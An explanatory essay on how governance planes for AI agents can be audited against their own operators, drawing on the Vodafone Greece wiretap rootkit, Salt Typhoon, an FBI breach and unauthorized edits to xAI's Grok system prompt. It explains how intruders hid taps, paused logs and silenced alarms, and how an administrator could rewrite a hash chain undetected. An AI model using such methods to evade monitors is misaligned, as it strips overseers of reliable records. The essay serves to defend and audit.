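# Self-auditing governance planes: how an oversight system can be checked against its own operators

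## What a governance plane is and why it needs oversight of its own

A governance plane is the part of a computer system that sets policy for the other parts, allows or refuses their actions, and keeps a record of those actions. The word "plane" comes from network engineering, which separates the traffic that configures a network from the traffic that does an organization's ordinary work. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls these the control plane and the data plane, and assigns decisions about access to the control plane. Companies now also apply the idea to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through software tools. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will try, so companies put the checks outside the agent, where, if the design works, nothing the model writes can alter them.

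A retailer might use AI agents to answer customer complaints and pay refunds, but require them to get approval from a policy service before issuing each refund. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells this arrangement and uses refunds as the example in its guide *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*. In the guide, a developer writes a one-line rule permitting refunds under $1,000 and attaches it to a gateway between the agent and the refund tool. The gateway allows a test request for $500 and refuses one for $2,000. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and it logs every decision. A customer who persuades the agent to issue a $2,000 refund still won't receive it, because the gateway checks the amount outside the model.

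Someone who can edit the number 1,000 is in a different position. The policy service has several parts, and each would give the person who controls it a different power.

| Part | Its job in the refund example | What control of it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Policy store | Holds the rule "refunds under $1,000" | Raising the limit, or exempting one favored agent |
| Decision engine | Compares each request with the rules and returns allow or deny | Returning "allow" regardless, while the stored rules still look correct |
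| Identity service | Establishes which agent or employee is asking | Passing off a stranger's program as the refund agent, or handing out administrator roles |
| Keys | Sign decisions and log entries | Forging approvals that later check as genuine |
| Log | Records requests, decisions and rule changes | Deleting an entry, inventing one, or pausing the record for an hour |
| Administrators' console | Gives staff one place to change the rest | Most of the above, through ordinary menus |

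Even read-only access is useful to an attacker because, as NIST points out, the tool that holds the access rules also shows which accounts are most worth stealing.

An administrator here is any person or program that can change the governance plane itself, and an administrative action is any act that changes or inspects it, such as editing a rule, granting a role or pausing the log. The definition includes programs because NIST has already described AI agents that deal with the policy components in place of a human administrator. Such an agent may log in with a simple software key where a human would need a second proof of identity, and an attacker who can interact with it might trick it into granting access.

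### Compromise, misuse and mistakes

In a compromise, someone who should have no control gains it, as when an outsider steals an administrator's password and raises the refund limit to $100,000. In misuse, someone abuses access that the company properly granted. For example, an employee raises the limit on Friday evening, an accomplice claims a refund, and the employee restores the limit before Monday. In an honest misconfiguration, an administrator means to type 1000 but types 10000.

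Misconfiguration is probably the easiest of these to fall into. To keep things simple, the AWS tutorial builds a gateway that does not check who is calling, with an instruction to turn authorization on in production that a team in a hurry could easily skip. The troubleshooting list includes a policy that has no effect, and the suggested fix is to check that the engine is attached in enforcing mode. AWS guards against some mistakes. Its service rejects a rule that names no particular gateway, and by default it rejects any policy that fails a check of its meaning, although a developer can switch off that second check. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning checks rules drafted in plain English for conditions that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. A $10,000 limit would probably pass, because it is well formed even though the company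 does not want it.

All three failures can leave the same line in the log: account admin-7 changed the refund limit from 1,000 to 10,000 at 18:04. An investigator can tell a compromise from misuse only by knowing who used the account, and misuse from a mistake only by knowing what that person was trying to do. The policy service's log records neither fact, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps a ticket requesting the change or the bank account that received the money.

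NIST warns in one short passage that an administrator with access to the rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and that a compromised component may open resources that should stay closed. It recommends careful configuration, monitoring, and an auditable log of every configuration change. The passage does not specify who keeps that log, or whether the administrator being audited can edit it.

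### One point of decision

How much damage any of this does depends on how much relies on a single service. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that one service should make every decision. Under the usual arrangement, Tallam writes, four systems may each judge an agent's action separately: the network firewall, the identity provider, the check on the device, and the check on how sensitive the data is. Each has only part of the information, so an agent could leak a confidential file by reading it and then sending an email outside the company, because the rules allow each step on its own. Tallam proposes a single "reasoning plane" that has access to the agent's whole plan, the chain of people and programs that delegated authority to it, and the history of the session. The reasoning plane alone decides, and the four older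 systems carry out its decisions.

There is a good case for centralizing checks, since scattered ones miss combinations and one rulebook is easier to review than four. But centralizing also lets compromise, misuse or error affect every agent at once, whether through a stolen password or an extra zero. AWS advertises that teams can set a boundary once and have it apply to all agents and tools, but a wrong boundary would apply just as widely. NIST also warns that an operational error at the hosting provider could make the policy components unreachable and stop an entire enterprise from functioning.

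Tallam's design merges the records as well as the decisions. It replaces four independent log streams with one evidence record, which the reasoning plane produces and the other systems annotate with what they did. The annotations preserve part of the old cross-check, but an auditor who could once compare four separately owned logs now starts with a single record.

*Think Before You Act* (2026), a design for agents that consult rules before acting, concentrates oversight further by putting the rules, the log of the agents' reasoning and the console for human operators on a single server. The paper presents this as a convenience because operators can do everything through one interface. The log is append-only, meaning the software adds entries but never alters old ones, but whoever administers the server may be able to bypass the software.

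*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) takes the opposite approach, at least toward the agent. It proposes running the governance plane under a different administrative identity from the agent's and, for high-risk systems, on a separate host or behind a separate security boundary, so that the agent cannot tamper with the policy, the audit trail or the shutdown channel. The paper does not implement this design, which would protect the plane from the agent but not from whoever holds the plane's administrative identity.

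### Who audits the auditor?

Suppose the refund company appoints an auditor to watch that person. The auditor may take bribes or may not look, and so needs watching too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" He was writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, and his point was that a clever wife begins with the guards. An attacker may likewise go for the policy service before going for the money.

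The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He first grants that the problem looks unsolvable. If guards need second-level guards, those need a third level, and so on forever, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available." Letting one guard watch several others helps only until the guards run out of capacity.

An institution's rules list the legal moves, but people can also choose illegal ones. Hurwicz defines enforcement as successful when each person finds the illegal moves less attractive than the legal ones. On that definition, a guard who is already better off staying honest needs no further guard. To use invented numbers, suppose the refund company's administrator could gain $50,000 from a fraud but would lose $500,000 in penalties and career earnings if it were discovered. The fraud stops paying once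 the chance of discovery passes one in ten. If the administrator can delete the log entry, that chance may drop close to zero, and then no plausible penalty would be large enough to deter the fraud.

Hurwicz finds several places where the chain of guards can end. Some rules need no human guard, such as those enforced by parking lot devices that slash the tires of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Some people will not behave corruptly even when they could profit. Hurwicz calls them intervenors if they also have the power and the inclination to restrain others, and he thinks they exist but are perhaps rare. The chain can also form a loop. Voters can throw out corrupt supervisors, who therefore have a reason to control the officials beneath them, and those officials police the voters. In the smallest loop, the first of three guards looks after the treasure, the second watches the first, the third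 watches the second, and the first also watches the third.

Self-interest can also be enough to make officials act against corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who held no elective office, set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The arrests advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

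Each of these endings assumes something that may be missing. The voters must be able to vote freely and be angry enough to act. Hurwicz says the circle of three works if "watching" succeeds in producing truthful behavior. That is a demanding condition, because nothing in the circle stops the three guards from dividing the treasure among themselves, much as the bribed officials shared their takings with the people above them. The sting needed officials who stood to gain from exposure, but a security manager whose bonus depends on a quiet year would be worse off. Hurwicz therefore concludes only that an endless chain of corrupt guards is possible but not inevitable, and that whether a rule is enforceable depends on the society. He gives Prohibition as an example of a rule that was never enforceable.

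### Designs that assume the problem away

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz reads this as assuming that all guardians are intervenors. Some current designs for governing AI agents also assume that the guardian needs no guard, usually by treating everything inside the governance plane as trustworthy. Tallam treats the reasoning plane this way, and its compromise is not among the threats that the architecture addresses.

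Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that reduces or restores an agent's authority as the evidence supporting that authority changes. Each change advances a version number, and a gateway refuses any action approved under an old number. In a test with a trading agent, the gateway stopped an order with an outdated approval before it reached the simulated broker. This protection works only if nobody can tamper with the version number. Shajari states that the evaluation assumes the agent cannot alter the policies, version numbers, decisions or enforcement paths. The evaluation did not test stolen credentials, forged delegations, manipulated evidence or a bypass of the gateway. Shajari leaves the trustworthiness of the supporting infrastructure as a separate problem.

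This assumption is fine in a paper about a different question, but a company that installs the design has to make it true by other means.

### Records that an administrator cannot quietly rewrite

Those means start from the weak point in Hurwicz's circle, which is the need for effective monitoring. A board, a customer or a regulator can fill the voters' role only if they can find out what the administrator did from a record that the administrator does not control. Attempts to provide such a record repeatedly use the same few devices.

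A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. The same log entry always gives the same hash, and an edited entry gives a different one. If the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to create a second entry with the same hash.

A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signed data has not changed since. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent and the governance service both sign a receipt for each action that the service evaluates, and an outsider can verify the receipt later. A valid signature shows which key produced it, but not whether the signed statement is true or whether an authorized party used the key.

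A hash chain is a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Edit entry 40, and its hash no longer matches the copy inside entry 41. The newest hash, known as the chain head, therefore commits to everything before it. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that alteration is detectable, though nothing prevents it. The catch is that an administrator with full control can edit entry 40, recompute every later link, and end up with a chain that looks perfect. (A later section works through an example from Kahuna, the control plane in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which governs its own agents too.)

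A witness is a party outside the operator's control that keeps or countersigns chain heads. If the refund company sends its chain head to a witness every night, an administrator who rewrites Friday's entries on Saturday produces a chain that no longer fits Friday night's head. Another section describes what this takes in practice, using the example of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A witness does not help when an entry was never logged.

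An auditor needs an independent party that records the same events. The refund company's bank already does this, so the auditor can check each record against the other. A payment with no matching approval suggests a bypass or a missing entry, and an approval with no payment suggests an invented entry or a failed transfer. The bank records only payments, so a change to the refund limit leaves no trace there until somebody exploits it. The auditor also needs to check that the two records are independent because, as Shajari notes of sources of evidence, two systems can look separate and still share infrastructure or an administrator.

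Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that whoever performs it cannot also approve it or erase the record of it. For example, one administrator proposes a new refund limit, a second approves it, and neither can delete from the log. Shajari observes that software can reproduce this old office control by requiring independent approval, but that agents have no straightforward equivalent of the professional responsibility and fear for one's career that also restrain human employees. The separation fails if one person holds both accounts, and an administrator who controls the identity service can create a second one.

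## Wiretapping without an audit trail: Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005

A telephone exchange has a function that lets police listen to a customer's calls once a court has agreed. This function, which is close to a governance plane, determines whose calls the exchange copies and where the copies go, and it is supposed to record each tap. Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders used it in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, to tap about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary depositions, technical documents and interviews.

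### Two lists that should match

To tap a phone lawfully in Greece, an officer obtains a court warrant and takes it to the phone company. Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer of Vodafone's exchanges, split the rest of the job between two pieces of software. An operator at the phone company enters the request in the interception management system, and a separate subsystem inside the exchange performs the tap. Whenever the target is on a call, this subsystem copies the conversation into a second stream and sends it to a line that the police use.

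The management system keeps a list of the taps that someone has requested, and the exchange keeps a list of the taps that are running. Every genuine tap starts as a request, so an auditor can compare the two lists to find taps that nobody requested. If the management system lists phones A, B and C while the exchange lists A, B, C and D, somebody is tapping D without a request.

This comparison would not catch an employee who typed a minister's number into the form without a warrant, because both lists would then contain the number. To catch that, the auditor would also need the court's own record of warrants.

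Vodafone had only half of this design. In early 2003 its technicians upgraded the exchanges to a software release that included the tapping subsystem, as Ericsson's accompanying letter stated. Vodafone had not bought the management system, which was optional. The exchanges could therefore tap phones, but an auditor would have had no list of requests to compare with the taps. Vodafone ordered the missing software only after the affair came to light, and Ericsson delivered it in less than three weeks.

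The missing list should have made an audit easier in one respect. If Vodafone was running no lawful taps through the new subsystem, the correct list of requests was empty and any tap was suspicious. Vodafone could have checked for taps without buying anything, but only if somebody knew the function was there and thought to look, and if the exchange reported its own taps accurately.

### How the software hid

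Intruders installed wiretapping software in three Vodafone Greece exchanges between August 4 and 10, 2004, a few days before the Athens Olympics opened. The exchanges, made by Ericsson, can be reprogrammed while running, because a restart would cut off calls and block emergency services. The intruders used this feature to change 29 of roughly 1,760 program modules. Their software started taps directly, without a wiretap request, and sent a copy of each target's calls to one of 14 mobile phones the intruders had registered, which Prevelakis and Spinellis call the shadow phones. It also texted these phones information about the calls, including the target's location.

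An ordinary tap would have put the target's number in an official register inside the exchange, but the rogue software kept its numbers in a private area of memory. It is therefore doubtful that the management system alone would have exposed these taps. An auditor comparing that system's list with the exchange's register would probably have found the prime minister's number in neither. Separate pieces of software kept the two lists, but the register of actual taps still came from the exchange, which the intruders controlled.

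They tampered with other checks as well. When a technician listed the programs running on the exchange, the list omitted the ones involved in the tapping. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders' software also falsified the exchange's checksums, short codes that technicians use to confirm that nobody has changed a program. A hidden control let the intruders turn off the transaction log, which records administrators' commands, and silence the alarm that was supposed to sound when anyone turned the log off. They could then add or remove targets without leaving an entry in the log.

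The alarm shows that Ericsson's designers foresaw the danger of an administrator pausing the log. But it depended on the same exchange as the log, so whoever controlled the exchange could disable both.

Security specialists call software that hides itself this way a rootkit. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose system such as a telephone exchange.

### Discovery by accident

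On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software at a fourth exchange, where they had installed it in October but had not yet used it for monitoring. The update interfered with how the exchange forwarded text messages from another phone company, and the messages went undelivered. The exchange automatically generated a failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault.

Ericsson's investigators started with the memory dumps. An exchange saves a copy of all its programs and data at regular intervals, mainly so that engineers can diagnose faults or recover from a crash. The investigators found two areas of memory filled with phone numbers, and then the programs that used them. They reconstructed the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code and ran it in a simulator to learn what it did. They worked out from older dumps when the tapping had taken place, which phones the intruders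 had tapped, and who had called whom. They could not recover the conversations because the exchange had not stored them.

The dumps worked because the intruders had altered the commands that technicians used to inspect the exchange, but not the raw copy of its memory. More thorough intruders might have falsified the dumps too, and Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software to rule this out. They also observe that Vodafone and Ericsson had all the information they needed long before the text messages failed, but nobody had examined it for signs of intrusion.

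Vodafone accidentally destroyed one copy of the rogue software on February 11, while Ericsson was still investigating. A routine software upgrade at one of the exchanges overwrote the intruders' changes.

### What the investigators lost

Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software on March 4. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on March 7, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. On March 9 the company's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died in an apparent suicide, though his family disputed that finding. Investigators never established any link between Tsalikidis and the tapping. On March 10 Koronias informed the prime minister's office. Vodafone did not contact the police or the independent privacy authority directly.

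Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that deactivating the software almost certainly warned the intruders, who could then switch off the shadow phones before the police could locate them. The article's timeline complicates this argument slightly, because the shadow phones made no calls after March 4, three days before the technicians isolated the code. Either something alerted the intruders earlier, or the phones were idle but still switched on, in which case the police might still have found them.

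Routine upgrades and record disposal destroyed much of the remaining evidence. The transaction logs might have recorded the original installation, but the exchanges kept them for only five days because the disk space was needed for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and nobody had kept the backups that company policy required. Vodafone also destroyed the visitor books covering January 2005 when their six-month retention period ended. Those books mattered because, according to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had been issued a visitor's badge.

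The visitor books had a partial duplicate. According to a sidebar by Steven Cherry and Harry Goldstein to *The Athens Affair*, one of the tapped exchanges stood on the campus of Intracom Telecom, a Greek company that had written software for Ericsson's exchanges for years. Visitors signed in at Intracom's gate and again at Vodafone's door. Intracom's records survived, but they were of little use because they did not show when Intracom's own employees, who were among those suspected, visited the exchange.

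The privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. In 2007 Prevelakis and Spinellis still could not tell whether the affair had been a compromise or misuse. Help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of it, and the intruders could have worked remotely.

### What a hash chain would have caught

If Vodafone had kept its transaction log as a hash chain and sent the chain head to an outside witness every night, the intruders could still have changed their list of targets undetected. Suppose entry 500 records a routine command at 2:00 p.m. At 2:05 an intruder pauses the log, adds a minister's number, and restarts the log at 2:09. The next routine command becomes entry 501 and links correctly to entry 500. That night's chain head also matches the log, because the command that added the number was never logged.

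Moving the hash chain to another machine would not have solved this. In Ericsson's design, a separate management processor already stored the logs on disk. If it had also built the chain, it would have chained whatever the compromised central processor sent it. If the exchange reported false checksums, as Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect, the chain would have preserved those too.

The pause leaves a four-minute gap in the log, but so would four minutes without any commands. The exchange could write an entry every minute to show that the log was running, but software with control of the exchange could write those entries too. A better check would be for an outside computer to send the exchange a harmless command at a random moment in each hour and confirm that it appeared in the log. A four-minute pause would keep that command out of the log about 7% of the time. If the intruders paused the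 log 30 times, in 30 different hours, the chance that at least one test command went missing would be about 87%. Intruders who knew of the test could suppress only their own commands, but that is harder to build than a way to pause the whole log.

A hash chain would have been more useful for the first days of August 2004. The rogue software could not hide anything until it was in place, so the exchange may well have logged the commands that installed it normally. A witness holding that day's chain head would have exposed any later attempt to delete those entries. But the intruders didn't need to delete them, because the exchange discarded them after five days and Ericsson didn't find the software until seven months later. A chain head can prove that particular entries existed, but it can't restore them. For that, Vodafone would have needed a copy of the entries, stored outside the exchange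 and kept for at least a year.

The access logs that Vodafone erased in July 2005 present the same difficulty. The erasure was undisputed, but investigators did not have the logs' contents.

### A record from outside the exchange

Exposing the taps themselves required evidence that the rogue software did not control. The shadow phones were a possible source, because the network had to connect a call to one of them during the target's call to deliver the copied conversation. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest that a statistical analysis of the call logs might have revealed this correlation. In a hypothetical case, a minister talks on the phone from 10:02 to 10:09, and an obscure mobile phone receives a call at exactly the same time. One such match could be a coincidence, but 40 in a month would be very hard to explain innocently.

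Phone companies already ran this kind of analysis, but their marketing departments did it, to study customers. Prevelakis and Spinellis propose training security staff to use the same tools, and combining the exchange's call records with billing and accounting data held elsewhere in the company. In the terms used here, the billing department could act as a second writer. How independent it would have been is uncertain, since billing data also begins in the exchange and more ambitious rogue software might have suppressed the shadow phones' records at the source. The other phone company, whose undelivered texts led to the discovery, was more independent than anyone inside Vodafone. (Later laboratory tests have measured how much a second writer catches; a separate section covers them.)

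Another option is to have less to audit. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, a short note by Spinellis that accompanied the article, reports that the security researcher Matt Blaze saw the affair as evidence that interception functions built into networks become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, made the same point and stressed logging and sound procedure, both of which Spinellis found severely lacking at Vodafone. Blaze's point applies especially to Vodafone because its network contained a tapping function that the company had not set up to use. But an operator that must carry out court orders cannot simply remove the function, so most phone companies have to choose how to monitor it.

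### Salt Typhoon

Two decades later, intruders reached the interception systems of American phone companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and the FBI jointly announced on November 13, 2024, that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

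News reports call the group Salt Typhoon and go further than the official statement. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the group breached at least nine American companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators concluded that the group had entered the systems that handle lawful interception requests, and that this allowed it to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. The statement lists the compromised communications and the copied court-order information separately, so it does not by itself establish that the hackers listened to calls through the interception systems, as the intruders in Athens did.

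Comparing requests with taps would expose a hacker who added a tap, but not one who only read the list of targets, since reading changes neither the requests nor the taps. For a foreign intelligence service, the list may be worth more than a tap, because it can show which of its agents the FBI has found. An audit of an interception system therefore has to record each time someone views or copies the list, as well as any changes.

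After the intrusions, CISA and partner agencies issued guidance that addresses the other weakness in Athens, the reliance on equipment to report its own state accurately. They tell phone companies to store the configuration of network equipment centrally and never to treat a device as the trusted source for its own configuration. They also advise testing and overwriting that configuration often, where feasible. Overwriting can remove a change that a device hides from inspection, and the accidental upgrade of February 2005 did so. But it also makes the central store a more valuable target, since a change made there would spread to every device.

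Before any of this came out, the government had commissioned an outside study of US telephone networks. Gallagher reports that the June 2022 study, done for CISA, found "major structural vulnerabilities", and that CISA withheld it from the public for four years despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is hard to establish. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signaling protocol that was among the weaknesses in the study, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Still, withholding the study kept its findings from most of the people who could have pressed the companies to act on them.

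### The FBI's surveillance records, 2026

On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal log information from one of its systems. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, a bureau spokesperson confirmed anomalous activity on an unclassified network, said the access came through a third party, and called the breach a "major incident" under the federal law on information security.

The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, quotes a notice to Congress that describes the system as holding personal information on the subjects of investigations and the results of pen register and trap-and-trace surveillance. These techniques record which numbers a phone calls and which numbers call it, but not what anyone says. According to the notice, the intruder got around the FBI's security controls by using the infrastructure of a vendor to a commercial internet provider. A later notice dates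 the "major incident" finding to March 23, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). It names no culprit and does not specify which data the intruder may have taken.

Other details come only from news reports. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* cites Fox News for the claim that the affected systems were in the US Virgin Islands. Bloomberg describes the networks as ones the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, but the notices, as quoted, describe stored surveillance results and do not mention anyone adding or changing a tap. *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026)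 reports that in November 2026 President Trump acknowledged the hacking of the FBI's crime database, a different system that police use to track wanted people and stolen property.

The FBI at least had a log that showed something abnormal, whereas Vodafone learned of its intruders from a fault in text messaging. But the breach also complicates the remedy that the Athens affair suggests, which is to have an auditor compare requests with taps. The auditor needs a copy of both lists, and a spy could use either copy to find out whom the police are watching. A witness that holds only chain heads avoids most of this risk because a hash does not reveal the entries behind it, but for the same reason the witness cannot be used to check whether a tap had a warrant.

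## An employee's change to a chatbot's instructions: xAI's Grok, 2025

Adding a few sentences of English to a chatbot's system prompt can change what the chatbot does, whereas the intruders in Athens had to write software to change what a telephone exchange did. The system prompt is text that a company places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to set the chatbot's role and rules. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users who tag it on the social network X. One version of its prompt opens with "You are Grok 3 built by xAI" and then lists the tools available to the model. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI says that editing the prompt can alter a chatbot's behavior quickly, without a full update.

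Editing a system prompt is an administrative action because the prompt sets policy for every conversation. The prompt is weaker than the refund limit described earlier, because it works only as far as the model follows it. But one edit reaches every user at once, and most users have no way of noticing it.

### May 14, 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unsupported claim about attacks on white farmers. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, users got these replies after asking how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and how much a baseball player had earned. CNBC reproduced the behavior.

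xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts, and then posted a short statement, which VentureBeat reprinted. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change, xAI said, had circumvented its existing review process for prompts.

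xAI did not name that person, publish the instruction, or explain how the person got around the review. It also did not explain why nobody noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. xAI's statement did not say this outright, although one remedy it promised concerned employees. The public evidence doesn't show whether this was misuse or a security compromise, or rule out that a manager asked for the change.

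The only known wording of the instruction comes from Grok's reply to a question from the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. Grok produced an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". That fits the behavior well, but chatbots often invent plausible text. Someone also deleted many of the replies from X, which xAI owned, so the surviving evidence is largely screenshots taken by users and journalists, who had kept a second record without planning to.

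xAI had told a similar story three months earlier. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation from cofounder Igor Babuschkin: an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, Musk was not involved, and xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin added that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. Users did catch the exact line, whereas in May they had to infer an instruction from strange answers. But nothing had stopped one employee from acting alone, and the review process that xAI had by May did not stop the next change either.

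### Three remedies

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes to them. It also promised new checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Publishing a chatbot's instructions lets outsiders object to specific rules they would otherwise never see, though it gives them no power to change those rules. In January 2026, reporters used Grok's published instructions to examine its safety rules. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that the rules prohibited sexual material involving children, but also directed Grok to "assume good intent" when users requested images of young women. The file containing the rules had not changed for two months.

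GitHub also keeps the history of the files as a hash chain. Anyone who copies it can act as a witness, so xAI could not quietly rewrite what it had published, though it could still leave something out.

Review is meant more to prevent changes than to detect them, and it works only if the software blocks any prompt that a second person has not approved and the person editing the prompt cannot also alter that software. xAI did not describe its new checks in enough detail to show whether they met either condition. An auditor could compare the list of approvals with a record of the prompts that went live, perhaps a chained record like Kahuna's, and treat any prompt without an approval as having bypassed review. Neither review nor this comparison would catch a harmful change that the reviewers had approved.

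A monitoring team can catch harmful changes of any origin, approved or not, because it looks at the chatbot's answers, but the effect has to be visible there. In May, a single reply about baseball was enough to reveal a problem. If an edit slanted only one answer in 1,000, a monitor who read 200 answers at random would have about an 18% chance of seeing even one slanted answer, and might not recognize it.

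### Changes the company wanted

On July 6, 2025, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added new lines to Grok's published prompts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a report in The Verge. One line told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Quiroz-Gutierrez cautioned at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the July changes, but xAI did not call them unauthorized.

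The New York Times later tested how such edits changed Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers rightward on more than half the questions, though answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test is good evidence that the prompt's wording shifts Grok's answers, but less direct evidence of what the live bot told people on X.

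New England Public Media (2025) describes an exchange in which Musk's role is clearer. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", in line with Musk's own views. Requiring employees to get approval would not have prevented this, because the head of the company wanted the change.

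### Which prompt is running?

On July 8, two days after the published change, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the new lines about media bias and political incorrectness caused this. His guess was sensible because these were the latest lines in the public file.

xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's engineers ran experiments, including ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes, and identified the lines responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said its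 staff noticed bad responses that morning and began investigating at once, so the promised monitoring may have shortened the episode, but it didn't prevent a day of antisemitic posts.

Willison found that the line was missing from the history of the published prompts. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the public file was inadequate, and proposed that the file update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. By xAI's own account, then, Grok had followed instructions that readers of the public file couldn't see. This need not have been deliberate, and in the terms used here, the July 7 update looks like an honest misconfiguration.

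If xAI published the prompt automatically, updates to the file wouldn't depend on staff remembering. But a script that copied only the main prompt would have missed the July lines if they reached the model by another route. To catch such lines, xAI would have to record the complete text just before the model receives it. That text also varies between conversations. The file quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* is a template, with passages that apply only when search or memory is switched on.

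Outsiders can ask the chatbot to reveal its prompt, as users did in February. This check became less reliable once xAI published the prompt, because a chatbot with internet access can repeat the published instructions while following different ones. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version available on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt. Willison first took this for secrecy, then added that it might be a display fault. Another user extracted some text, but Willison noted that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

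Outsiders can also compare the published instructions with the chatbot's behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or other controls on the output could have this effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for transparency about such controls.

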